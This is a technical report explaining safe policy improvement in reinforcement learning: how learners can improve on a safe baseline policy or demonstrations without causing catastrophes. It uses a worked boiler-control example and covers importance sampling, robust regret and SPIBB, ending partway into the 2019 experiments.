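# Safe policy improvement from baseline policies and demonstrations without experiencing catastrophes

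## Why start from a policy that is already safe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions from a numerical reward. The agent usually tries actions, observes the results and shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. This works well in games and simulators, where losing does no harm, but badly on a power station, where some outcomes are so bad or so hard to reverse that they must not happen even once during learning. Such an outcome is called a catastrophe. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2017) allows an agent to take poor actions while it learns, but not actions whose consequences are orders of magnitude worse.

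In most settings where a catastrophe is possible, a person or a controller already does the job acceptably. The *baseline policy* is the rule they follow to choose actions. If nobody has written that rule as a program, there may still be *demonstrations*, which are recordings of the person or controller at work. A learner can start from either one and depart from it only where the data justify doing so.

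### What a penalty cannot teach

A large negative reward for catastrophes cannot teach an agent to avoid them until one has happened, because the agent's estimates depend only on rewards it has received. A penalty for a burst boiler, however large, has no effect on those estimates until a boiler bursts. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry et al., 2017) argues that, without prior knowledge, a model-free agent avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. Model-free agents learn the value of actions directly from experience, without building a model of their surroundings. Ordinary exploration makes the problem worse, since common methods either occasionally pick an action at random or treat untried actions as promising.

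An agent that learns to avoid catastrophes by causing them may need to cause far more than a handful. Saunders and colleagues tested this on three Atari games, defining certain events as catastrophes, such as the paddle in Pong coming near the bottom of the screen. An agent with no oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. Another agent received a heavy penalty for each catastrophe, which in two of the games exceeded anything it could earn in a whole episode. It caused far fewer catastrophes, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to be heading for zero in any of the games. In Pong, the experimenters traced this to forgetting. Once the agent had mostly stopped causing catastrophes, its neural network gradually lost what it had learned from them, and the agent had to cause more to relearn it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*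 (2016) reports the same pattern in deep Q-networks, a standard algorithm of the time, which kept returning to catastrophic states for as long as they went on learning.

These are toy problems and old algorithms, and a better memory might well cure the forgetting. It would do nothing about the first catastrophe.

So the agent's knowledge of danger has to come from something other than its own accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) discusses several alternatives. Designers can write rules against known dangers, which works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. The agent can make its mistakes in a simulator, to the extent that the simulator is accurate. It can also learn from demonstrations, and here the paper suggests an early version of the approach this report covers, in which demonstrations provide a baseline policy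 and any further exploration stays within a limited distance of it. The suggestion is one sentence long and includes no algorithm or definition of distance. A good deal of later work tries to define that limit. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) starts from the same premise, that an agent needs prior knowledge to anticipate danger without harmful trial and error, and that a policy is one way to supply it.

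However, a policy doesn't record why operators act as they do. They may avoid a setting because it once hurt a colleague, because the manual forbids it, or because it is a nuisance to use, but the policy shows only that they avoid it. Copying the policy is also riskier than it looks. Saunders and colleagues warn that any deviation between the human and the copy can produce an unsafe action, and that later reinforcement learning can reintroduce catastrophic behaviour.

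### Decisions, returns and data

The standard mathematical model of the problem is the Markov decision process. As Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it, it has five parts:

- a set of states s (the situations the agent can be in);
- a set of actions a;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
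- a reward r(s, a) for each step;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Since both the policy and the environment can involve chance, one compares policies by their expected return. The value of an action is the expected return after taking that action once and following the policy from then on:

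Q^π(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

If a learner knew the Q-values exactly, it could improve any policy by moving probability towards the actions with higher Q. A rare disaster contributes to Q a small probability multiplied by a large loss. An estimate from data in which the disaster never happened counts that product as zero.

Online learning collects data during training, typically with the latest version of the policy. In offline reinforcement learning, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues describe it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an existing policy collects the dataset once, and the learner does not interact with the environment until training is over. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the usual reasons for learning from a plant's historical records: active exploration can be too expensive or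 dangerous, or just impractical. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), a study of a single research factory, concludes that learning on the live system looks feasible there but still needs methods for safe exploration.

In a real case close to the example below, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (*DeepThermal*, 2021) used human operators' logs to train a controller for coal-fired generating units, each with some 70 to 100 main control variables. They ruled out trials on the plant during training because a bad policy could be disastrous. They could not build a high-fidelity simulator, so they learned an imperfect one from the logs. They report that the system went into use at four large Chinese plants and improved combustion efficiency. But offline learning removes the danger only during training, and the finished policy can still cause harm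 once it is controlling the plant.

The size of that danger depends largely on what the data contain. The *support* of a dataset is the set of situations and actions that occur in it. *Coverage* is how well the data represent the situations a particular policy would encounter and the actions it would take, so the same dataset can cover one policy well and another hardly at all.

### A boiler with a clean record

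Suppose a boiler controller repeatedly handles the same situation, such as an ordinary evening load. It has four options: fire at Low, Medium or High, or Vent steam. The log holds 10,000 decisions made in this situation and no boiler failures, so the log is a *clean record*.

| Action | Times recorded | Mean reward | Baseline's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Medium | 995 | 1.2 | 0.0995 |
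| High | 5 | 2.0 | 0.0005 |
| Vent | 0 | none | 0 |

Unknown to the learner, High bursts the boiler once in every 100 uses on average. Low and Medium never do. The baseline earns about 1.02 per decision and bursts the boiler about once in 200,000 decisions, so it is acceptably but not perfectly safe.

Now suppose the learner treats the recorded averages as accurate. It models the environment they imply and finds the best policy for it, an approach that *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) calls Basic RL. Every recorded use of High left the boiler intact, so in the modeled environment High gives a reward of 2.0 with no risk of damage. The learner picks High every time and expects to double the baseline's reward.

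The log contains no evidence against this. The chance that five uses of High produce no burst is 0.99⁵, or 95%, but the chance of at least one burst in 100 consecutive uses is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The baseline's chance over 100 steps is about 0.05%. The learner has therefore made a burst more than 1,000 times as likely, based on five data points that were all accurate.

A longer log from the same operators may not help much. With 100,000 decisions, they would use High about 50 times, and the chance that all 50 uses went well is still 60%. Chen and colleagues give a clearer example of why more data may not solve the problem. Two options have true mean rewards of 1 and 0, and the data contain N − 1 noisy rewards from the better option and one from the worse. A learner that picks the option with the higher average observed reward chooses the worse one at least 7.5% of the time, however large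 N is, because all the extra data come from the better option and the worse one is still judged on a single noisy reward.

Their learner goes wrong because of a lucky draw. I think the boiler's learner has a harder problem, because 2.0 is an accurate average of High's rewards on an ordinary day. If the five rewards all lay close to 2.0, an error bar based on their spread would be narrow and would miss the burst, just as the average does. The number of uses is more informative than the spread. Five uses without a burst are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a burst rate as high as 45% per use. Even 995 uses of Medium without a burst exclude only rates above about 0.3%, and at that rate 100 steps of Medium would cause a burst about one time in four. Medium is in fact harmless, but the log alone is not enough evidence to meet the standard a boiler's owner would want.

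Chen and colleagues measure the data's coverage of the best policy by the largest ratio between how often that policy would reach a situation and take a given action there and how often the data contain that combination. The same ratio applies to any candidate policy. It is 1/0.0995, or about 10, for a policy that always chooses Medium, 2,000 for one that always chooses High, and infinite for one that always chooses Vent. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that consistent improvement is impossible from the data alone when the ratio is infinite. Nobody can tell from the data whether Vent is the best action in the table or the worst. The calculation is easy for the boiler because it has only one situation. In general, nobody can compute Chen and colleagues' ratio exactly from the data because it depends on the best policy, which is unknown.

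### Two meanings of "safe"

Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning "an overloaded term", and this report distinguishes two of its meanings. In *safe policy improvement* (SPI), a new policy is safe if, with high probability, its expected return is at most a small margin below the baseline's. In the other sense, a policy is safe if the probability of a catastrophe stays below a stated limit.

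A policy can improve expected return without avoiding catastrophes, or the reverse. Suppose a burst carries a penalty of 50 units of reward and a crew can restore the boiler at once. Always choosing High then earns an average of 0.99 × 2.0 − 0.01 × 50 = 1.48 per decision, compared with the baseline's 1.02, but it has a 63% chance of bursting the boiler within 100 steps. The penalty would have to exceed about 96 before the expected return fell below the baseline's. Always choosing Low never bursts the boiler but earns 1.00, so it fails the test of return unless the margin allows a 2% loss.

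*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) expresses the limit on catastrophe as a joint chance constraint, which requires that the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point during a run not exceed a threshold. Few methods use this constraint directly because it is hard to optimise. A common substitute limits the expected number of unsafe steps. This number is never smaller than the probability of at least one unsafe step, so holding it to 0.05 holds the probability to 5% or less. For 100 uses of High, with repairs, the expected number of bursts is 1.0 and the probability of at least one is 0.63.

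*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this into a cost function. For a probability limit δ over T + 1 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe step has a cost of −δ/(T + 1). Without discounting, the total cost is the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so an expected total of zero or less guarantees that the policy meets the limit. Discounting introduces a small error, which vanishes as γ approaches 1. The converse does not hold, because a policy that rarely enters an unsafe region but stays there for many steps can meet the limit and still have a positive expected total.

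Many papers constrain only the expected cost and let the user choose the budget. For instance, Wendl and colleagues require the expected discounted cost, which is separate from the reward, to stay below a fixed budget in every episode of learning. How much catastrophic risk such a budget allows depends on its size. If we ignore discounting, and a burst has a cost of 1 and the budget for 100 steps is also 1, always choosing High has an expected cost exactly equal to the budget.

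Adding a separate safety cost does not by itself fix a learner that relies on averages, either. Every action in the boiler's log has a recorded cost of zero, so a learner that estimates costs the same way it estimates rewards would conclude that High is within any budget and choose it again.

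## What a guarantee of being no worse than the baseline covers

Safe policy improvement compares policies by a single number, the expected return. Write ρ(π) for the expected return of the policy a learner proposes and ρ(π_b) for that of the baseline. A method achieves SPI if

Pr[ρ(π) ≥ ρ(π_b) − ζ] ≥ 1 − δ

The user chooses ζ (zeta), the largest acceptable drop in return, and δ (delta), the acceptable chance of a bigger drop. The boiler's baseline has a discounted return of about 102 when γ = 0.99. With ζ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the method must have a 95% chance of proposing a policy with an expected return of at least 101. The guarantee doesn't limit how bad the policy may be in the other 5% of cases.

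### What the probability refers to

In the frequentist interpretation, the 95% is a probability over the datasets that a fixed environment could produce, since the true expected return of a given policy is a fixed number. If the operators filled many logs on the same boiler, and the learner ran once on each, at most 5% of the runs would produce a policy whose true expected return is below the limit. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) takes this view and defines safety as a property of the algorithm. In that paper, calling a single policy safe means that the data justify a certain confidence in it.

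The Bayesian answer keeps the dataset fixed and lets the environment vary. It starts from a prior, which gives each possible environment a probability before any data arrive, and updates it using the dataset. The inequality must then hold in a set of environments with a total updated probability of at least 95%. Laroche and colleagues start from this version.

A frequentist guarantee holds for any boiler, but the log we actually have may be among the 5% for which the method fails. A Bayesian guarantee applies to that particular log, but is reliable only if the prior is, and the prior matters a great deal for an action with five recorded uses.

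Both constants cost data, at very different rates. Laroche and colleagues give a condition under which even Basic RL, which treats the recorded averages as exact, achieves SPI. The dataset must contain every action in every state at least this many times:

N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)

Here V is the largest possible size of the return, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For the boiler, with one state, four actions and rewards no larger than 2, V is 200 and N comes to about 18 billion uses of each action. Halving ζ quadruples that number, while cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% adds only 40%. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, since it has to cover the worst case. Practical methods need much less data because they restrict which policies they accept. But the condition's dependence on V matters for catastrophes. If a burst gives a reward of −50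 instead of one between 1 and 2, the largest reward in absolute size is 25 times bigger and N grows 625-fold.

### Testing a candidate on reweighted records

Thomas and colleagues estimate how well a new policy would perform by reweighting trajectories collected with the baseline policy. Each trajectory is a complete run of states, actions and rewards. The procedure has five steps.

1. Put one-fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
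2. Search the training set for a single candidate policy that looks good and seems likely to pass the test.
3. For each test trajectory, multiply together the ratios π(a | s)/π_b(a | s) for all its steps, and multiply the trajectory's return by the result.
4. From these weighted returns, compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return.
5. If the bound reaches a level the user has chosen, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found", and the baseline stays in charge.

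The weighting in step 3 is called importance sampling. A course of events that the new policy would produce three times as often as the baseline would counts three times. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return, provided the baseline has some chance of taking each action the new policy might take. Setting the level in step 5 to the baseline's return minus ζ gives the SPI definition.

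Step 1 splits the data because a learner that tests many policies on the same data will eventually find one that passes by luck. With two policies, each having a 5% chance of passing wrongly, the chance of at least one false pass can reach 10%. Testing only one candidate on the held-out data avoids this within a single round, but the problem returns when the user repeats the procedure. The 2015 paper put the chance of ever accepting a bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. At δ = 0.05, that bound reaches 100% after twenty rounds, so it no longer gives any guarantee over the whole series.

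In the boiler example, the test usefully rejects High, the action Basic RL would pick, because the log has too little data on that action. The calculation treats each decision as a one-step trajectory and assumes that every use of Medium gave a reward of exactly 1.2. For a candidate that always chooses Medium, each recorded Medium has a weight of about 10 and everything else has a weight of zero, so the weighted average is 1.2. The strictest of Thomas and colleagues' three bounds, computed on four-fifths of the log, is about 1.08, which beats the baseline's 1.02, so the candidate passes. For a candidate that always chooses High, the test set holds about four relevant decisions, each with a weight of 2,000. The weighted average is 2.0, but the lower bound is below zero, so the candidate fails. A candidate that always vents also fails, because every decision has a weight of zero.

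The other two bounds need fewer trajectories but rest on assumptions that Thomas and colleagues admit are false, though reasonable with enough data. One treats the average of the weighted returns as normally distributed. The other, the bootstrap, estimates the spread of the average by resampling the recorded returns 2,000 times. On Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley, the basic version of the method first allowed an improvement at 900 trajectories with the strict bound. A version that repeats the procedure as data come in needed as few as 50 with the bootstrap. Wrong acceptances on Mountain Car stayed below 0.6%, against an allowed 5%, and none occurred in a small gridworld or a digital marketing problem. These results are reassuring about ordinary losses, but none of the three problems includes a rare disaster, and resampling cannot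 produce a burst that the log doesn't contain.

### Why long horizons need so much data

The boiler example worked because each decision was independent of the others. Over a longer run, the ratios for the individual steps multiply. Suppose a new policy makes a modest change, choosing Medium about 20% of the time instead of 10% and Low correspondingly less often. The variance of the weight is about 2 over ten steps but more than 40,000 over a hundred, and the log of 10,000 decisions contains only 100 trajectories of that length. If the new policy always chooses Medium, only trajectories in which the operators chose Medium at all 100 steps have any weight, and they would produce about one of these in 10¹⁰⁰ runs.

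Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, derive the general form. If C is the largest ratio at any single step and H is the number of steps, the weight can be as large as C^H, and the number of trajectories that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to C^H. This stays manageable only if C exceeds 1 by no more than roughly 1/H, so over 100 steps the new policy could raise an action's probability by only a few per cent of its current value. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, prove that the squared error can grow as fast as 2^H, and that a popular lower-variance variant of importance sampling has the same problem.

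Sampling can fail to reveal this growth in variance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which the true variance is 2.8 at four steps and 5.8 billion at 64. A simulation of 100,000 episodes estimated a lower variance for 64 steps than for 32, even though the true variance is higher at 64, because the trajectories that account for nearly all the variance were too rare to appear. An engineer using a real log could underestimate the variance in the same way and conclude that the estimate was stable.

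Jiang and Xie show how odd this is with an example much like the boiler, with one state and two actions. Averaging each action's rewards is enough to evaluate it, yet importance sampling over whole trajectories still needs exponentially many of them, because it ignores that every trajectory keeps passing through the same state. Methods that use the state avoid this exponential data requirement in such cases, but only if the recorded state contains everything that affects what happens next. Importance sampling doesn't need such a complete record, which is an advantage on a plant where nobody measures tube thickness. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reports that in large state spaces, no method avoids exponential data needs in general without further assumptions.

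Another option is to change less of the policy. Guo and colleagues show that if the new policy differs from the old one only in a three-step routine that runs once per trajectory, the effective horizon is three steps, however long the trajectory is. A boiler's owner could test a new ignition sequence this way, but not a new firing policy for the whole evening.

### Comparing both policies in every model the data allow

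Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, build a model of the environment instead. They estimate the transition probabilities from the data and attach an error e(s, a) to each state and action, which shrinks with the square root of the number of times the data contain that combination. Every model whose transition probabilities lie within these errors is admissible. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true environment is one of them. They then look for the policy that maximises

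min over admissible models M of [ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M)]

The method scores each policy by its performance minus the baseline's, in the admissible model where that difference is smallest, and chooses the policy with the highest score. The baseline scores zero, so the chosen policy scores at least zero. If the true environment is one of the admissible models, the chosen policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline, with ζ = 0.

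Both returns should come from the same model because subtracting one from the other then cancels the uncertainty that the two policies share. The more obvious test, which compares the new policy's return in its worst model with the baseline's return in its best, can reject a policy that is better in every model. Petrik and colleagues give an example with two states. In one, the data are precise and the baseline makes a slightly poor choice. In the other, both policies act identically, but the data are so imprecise that the outcome may be anything from −10 to +10. The new policy earns 1 more than the baseline in every model, but the test rejects it because its worst return is −9 and the baseline's best is +10. If the errors are large enough, the test rejects even a copy of the baseline.

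Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, and the solution may have to randomise between actions. Their practical version mostly did better than the alternatives in experiments on a grid of customer states and on trading energy with a battery, especially with little data. It assumes that the estimated transition probabilities for the baseline's actions contain no error. This is plausible for a baseline that always takes the same action in a given state, since the log then has plenty of data on that action. Laroche and colleagues object that when the baseline takes every action some of the time, the method assumes there are no errors at all and becomes Basic RL. The boiler is close to this case. Its baseline uses High once in 2,000 decisions, and treating the estimates for High as exact for that reason would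 bring back the original mistake.

Without the shortcut, the method is very cautious. Suppose each decision ends with the boiler either running or burst, a burst carries a penalty of 50, and a crew repairs it at once. At δ = 0.05, Petrik and colleagues' formula allows burst rates up to 1.9% for Low, 5.7% for Medium and 80% for High. Low is better than Medium in some of the allowed models and worse in others, and High's rank is just as uncertain. No change to the baseline improves on it in every allowed model, so the method keeps the baseline, although always choosing Medium would in fact be better and perfectly safe.

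That caution depends on someone listing "burst" as a possible state. If the engineers build the state list from the log, the boiler has one state, every action leads back to it with certainty, and there is only one admissible model. Petrik and colleagues take the rewards as known, so High is worth 2.0 in that model and the method chooses it. The error terms cover misjudged probabilities of listed outcomes, but not outcomes missing from the list.

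### From "no worse" to "no catastrophe"

It is tempting to argue that since the baseline has never caused a disaster, and the new policy is provably no worse, the new policy won't cause one either. That argument needs four premises:

- the baseline is acceptably safe;
- the new policy will run in the same environment that produced the data;
- the reward registers the catastrophe, at a high enough price;
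- the data could have revealed the danger if it existed.

Often the only evidence that the baseline is safe is its clean record. Ten thousand decisions without a burst are consistent, at the 95% level, with a burst rate as high as 0.03% per decision (calculated below). That is sixty times the baseline's true rate and would mean about a 3% chance of a burst in every 100 decisions. Years of operation, inspections and engineering knowledge can make the case for safety much stronger, but they come from outside the dataset. An SPI guarantee is relative to the baseline, so if the baseline is dangerous, the guarantee permits an equally dangerous policy.

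An environment can be more or less stable. Thomas and colleagues say their guarantees become approximate if it changes, and mention that companies often retrain advertising policies daily for this reason. A boiler also changes as it accumulates scale and switches fuels. The new policy can itself create conditions that the old one never did. The operators used Medium about one time in ten, so the metal usually had time to cool before the next use. If heat builds up over successive uses, then 995 scattered uses give little idea of what 995 in a row would do. A complete state description would include the metal's temperature, but the log may not record it.

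The circumstances in which operators chose an action can mislead in a similar way. *An Orthogonal Learner for Individualized Outcomes in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists the absence of hidden confounding among the standard assumptions for judging one policy from another's data, which means that nothing outside the recorded state influences both the choice of action and its result. If the operators fired at High only right after an inspection, and the log doesn't mention inspections, the boiler was in better condition during the five clean uses than it will be when the learner controls it.

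The reward premise fails most simply when the learner leaves out rewards that arrive late. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a case in which a greedy action earns a steady reward and then incurs a penalty M at the end of the episode. A learner that adds up rewards over only the first H steps, a common shortcut in long tasks, leaves out M, so it rates the greedy policy as optimal. The resulting loss can be arbitrarily large because M can be any size. The same problem arises when high firing corrodes a tube that fails the following month.

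Even a penalty that arrives on time must be large enough for "no worse in return" to imply "about as safe". With a penalty of 50 per burst, always choosing High improves expected return, so a valid SPI method may recommend it once it has enough data. No action earns more than 2.0, and the baseline earns about 1.02 before any burst penalties. If the penalty per burst is P, a policy that matches the baseline's return can therefore have a burst rate at most 0.98/P above the baseline's. The baseline's rate is one in 200,000, so P must be at least about 196,000 to keep the new policy's rate below twice that.

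Assigning a burst such a large loss makes the guarantee meaningful but very hard to obtain. Thomas and colleagues' strict bound requires returns rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the user must state the worst possible return in advance. Always choosing Medium passed the earlier test on the assumption that no reward falls below zero. If the user allows for a loss of 50, the same candidate fails, and it would need more than five million test decisions to pass, even if none of them led to a burst. Allowing for a loss of 196,000 raises the required amount of data by several more orders of magnitude. The test therefore easily certifies the candidate for a user who doesn't know about bursts, but returns "No Solution Found" when the user includes their full loss.

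Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argues that designers should give safety its own signal because it is hard to build one reward that produces both good performance and safe behaviour. With a separate signal, designers don't have to decide how much a safety violation should reduce the reward, but a log that records no violations is still a problem.

### What a clean record can rule out

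Whether the data could have revealed the danger is a question of counting. Suppose an action causes a failure with probability p at each use, independently of the other uses. The chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a record this clean would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for n above 30 to surgeons reading reports of new operations with no complications. High has only five uses, so the boiler's figures below come from the exact formula.

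| Action | Clean uses | 95% upper limit on burst rate | Chance of a burst in 100 uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 0.033% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 995 | 0.30% | 26% |
| High | 5 | 45% | nearly 100% |
| Vent | 0 | 100% | 100% |

Medical researchers work with limits of this size. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients, a number its investigators considered feasible within two years. They calculated that if none had liver trouble, they could be 95% confident that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. That limit may be good enough for a single patient weighing pain against a small risk. But a controller repeats its decision all day, and its owner might want to limit the chance of a catastrophe to one in a million per use. Showing that with the same confidence takes about three million uses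 without a catastrophe. The boiler's operators choose Medium about one time in ten, so they would need some 30 million decisions, or 57 years at one decision a minute.

A learner can therefore raise the expected return and the unexcluded risk together. If it moves from choosing Medium about 10% of the time to nearly 100%, the expected reward per decision rises from 1.02 to nearly 1.20. The risk from Medium that the log fails to exclude rises from 0.03% per decision (a tenth of 0.30%) to 0.30%, or from about 3% to 26% over 100 decisions. This tenfold increase equals the density ratio, which is how many times more likely the new policy is to take the action than the baseline is. In general, if an action makes up a fraction q of n clean decisions, the log contains qn uses of it, and the limit on its risk is about 3/(qn) per use. Taking it every time therefore multiplies the baseline's own limit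 of 3/n by 1/q. Medium is in fact harmless, so the learner would have been right to switch. But if Medium burst the boiler once in 2,000 uses, there would still be about a 61% chance of seeing the same 995 clean uses in the log.

The count is also optimistic, because it assumes that the log would have recorded every failure. A boiler log that records only bursts, for example, would omit the cracks that precede them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a report of zero events.

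Prior knowledge can supply information about the burst rate that the count of bursts can't. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues for putting everything one knows into the prior when the event has never occurred, partly because supposedly neutral priors give different estimates. For example, after five uses of High without a burst, a prior that treats all burst rates as equally likely gives an expected rate of one in seven, while Jeffreys' prior, also meant to be neutral, gives one in twelve. Both are far above the true rate of one in a hundred, and an engineer who knew the boiler's pressure rating could make a better estimate than either. A guarantee based on that estimate is only as sound as the engineer's knowledge, but that seems reasonable as long as the user can see which part came from the data.

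The log contains no examples of Vent because the baseline never takes that action. Two boilers could be identical except that venting steam is harmless on one and destroys the other. Any log the baseline could produce would be equally probable on both, so even ten million more decisions from the same operators wouldn't help. Venting would destroy the second boiler, but a learner that never vents gives up whatever venting would have gained on the first. The more reliably operators avoid a fatal action, the less their records contain about it. A learner can avoid such actions, as Laroche and colleagues' method does. Otherwise it needs information from outside the recorded outcomes, such as a shield that blocks actions an engineer has listed as dangerous, or an inference that the operators never vented because they knew it was dangerous.

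## Keeping the baseline's choices where data are scarce

A learner can avoid using an action more often than the baseline does when the log has too few records of that action. In 2019, Laroche and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). The learner may change the baseline where the log has plenty of data, and must copy it everywhere else. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not the resampling method of the same name.

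### Count, copy, reassign

SPIBB needs the log, the baseline's action probabilities and a threshold N∧, which the user chooses. It has five steps.

1. Count how often the log contains each action in each state, and estimate rewards and transition probabilities from the recorded averages.
2. Mark an action as rare in a state if the log contains it there fewer than N∧ times.
3. Give each rare action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it.
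4. Give all the remaining probability to the well-tested action with the highest estimated value.
5. Re-estimate the values under the new policy, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Step 5 matters because an action's value depends on what the policy does afterwards. The boiler has only one situation, so one pass is enough. With N∧ = 50, High and Vent are rare, and Low and Medium are well tested. Medium has a higher recorded reward than Low, so it gets all of Low's probability.

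| Action | Times recorded | Baseline | SPIBB, N∧ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Medium | 995 | 0.0995 | 0.9995 |
| High | 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Vent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mean reward rises from 1.020 to 1.200 per decision. The burst rate stays at one in 200,000, since Medium is harmless and High is as rare as before. Basic RL, given the same log, chose High every time.

SPIBB would have treated a harmless action with five recorded uses the same way as High, because it responds to the number of uses and not to danger. Any threshold from 6 to 995 produces the policy in the table. At 5 or below, High counts as well tested and the learner always chooses it. Above 995, Medium also counts as rare, so only Low can receive the remaining probability and the policy is identical to the baseline.

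The range from 6 to 995 depends on the length of the log. Suppose the same operators record 100,000 decisions instead of 10,000, and the user keeps N∧ at 50. There is then about a 30% chance that the log contains at least 50 uses of High and no burst. In that case SPIBB switches to High entirely, and the boiler has a 63% chance of bursting within the next 100 decisions. Fifty uses without a burst rule out only burst rates above 5.8% at the 95% level. A user who worries about rare disasters should therefore derive the threshold from the failure rate they need to rule out. For a rate of one in 100,000, that takes about 300,000 uses without a failure. The experiments below mostly use thresholds between 3 and 20.

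Laroche and colleagues also tested a relaxed variant of Πb-SPIBB, called Π≤b-SPIBB, which may give a rare action less probability than the baseline does, but never more. In the boiler, both variants give the same policy, because High has the best recorded reward in the log and the relaxed variant therefore doesn't reduce its probability. If one of the five uses of High had ended in a burst with a penalty of 50, High's average would be −8.4 and the relaxed variant would stop using it. The original would still fire at High once in 2,000 decisions, because it copies the baseline's rare choices regardless of their results. The relaxed variant seems more sensible for a boiler, but only the original has a proof.

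### The theorem and its bound

Laroche and colleagues prove that the original variant achieves SPI with probability at least 1 − δ and a margin of

ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N∧) × ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ) ) − [ρ̂(π) − ρ̂(π_b)]

V is again the largest possible size of the return, and ρ̂ is the expected return in the model estimated from the log. The bracket is therefore the estimated improvement in that model, and the term before the bracket allows for errors in the model.

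In rough outline, if an action has at least N∧ records, its estimated transition probabilities are probably close to the true ones, and the square root bounds the total error. The proof treats each well-tested action, together with any copied steps that follow it, as one larger action. The estimated and true returns of any policy of this type therefore differ by at most 2V/(1 − γ) times the square root. Comparing two such policies, SPIBB's and the baseline, doubles the 2 to a 4.

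The similar bound for Basic RL requires enough records of every action in every state. The logs in Laroche and colleagues' experiments always had too few records of some actions in some states, which made that bound trivial. In SPIBB's bound, the user sets N∧, so it doesn't depend on the data. Where the log has too few records, the learner loses a chance to improve on the baseline, but the guarantee doesn't change.

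A long horizon also hurts SPIBB less than it hurts importance sampling. For a fixed V, SPIBB's possible shortfall is proportional to 1/(1 − γ), the usual measure of how far ahead a discounted learner looks. In a task with steady rewards, such as the boiler, V also grows with the horizon, so the shortfall grows with the square of the horizon. This is still much slower than the exponential growth with importance sampling.

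The bound is still not useful at N∧ = 50. For the boiler, with γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, the bound's long term is about 38,400 and the expected improvement is 18. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the return is no more than about 38,400 below the baseline's, but the returns of any two policies on this boiler differ by at most 400. Bringing ζ down to 1 would take about 205 million recorded uses of Medium. The boiler's improvement is real, but with this log the theorem gives no reason to believe in it.

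### What the 2019 experiments found

Laroche and colleagues ran their main test on a 5 × 5 grid. An agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the opposite corner. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time, sideways 20% and backwards 5%. The baseline has an expected return of 0.4, and the best policy has 0.6. The researchers generated a dataset with the baseline, trained each algorithm on it, measured the true return of the resulting policy, and repeated the procedure 100,000 times.

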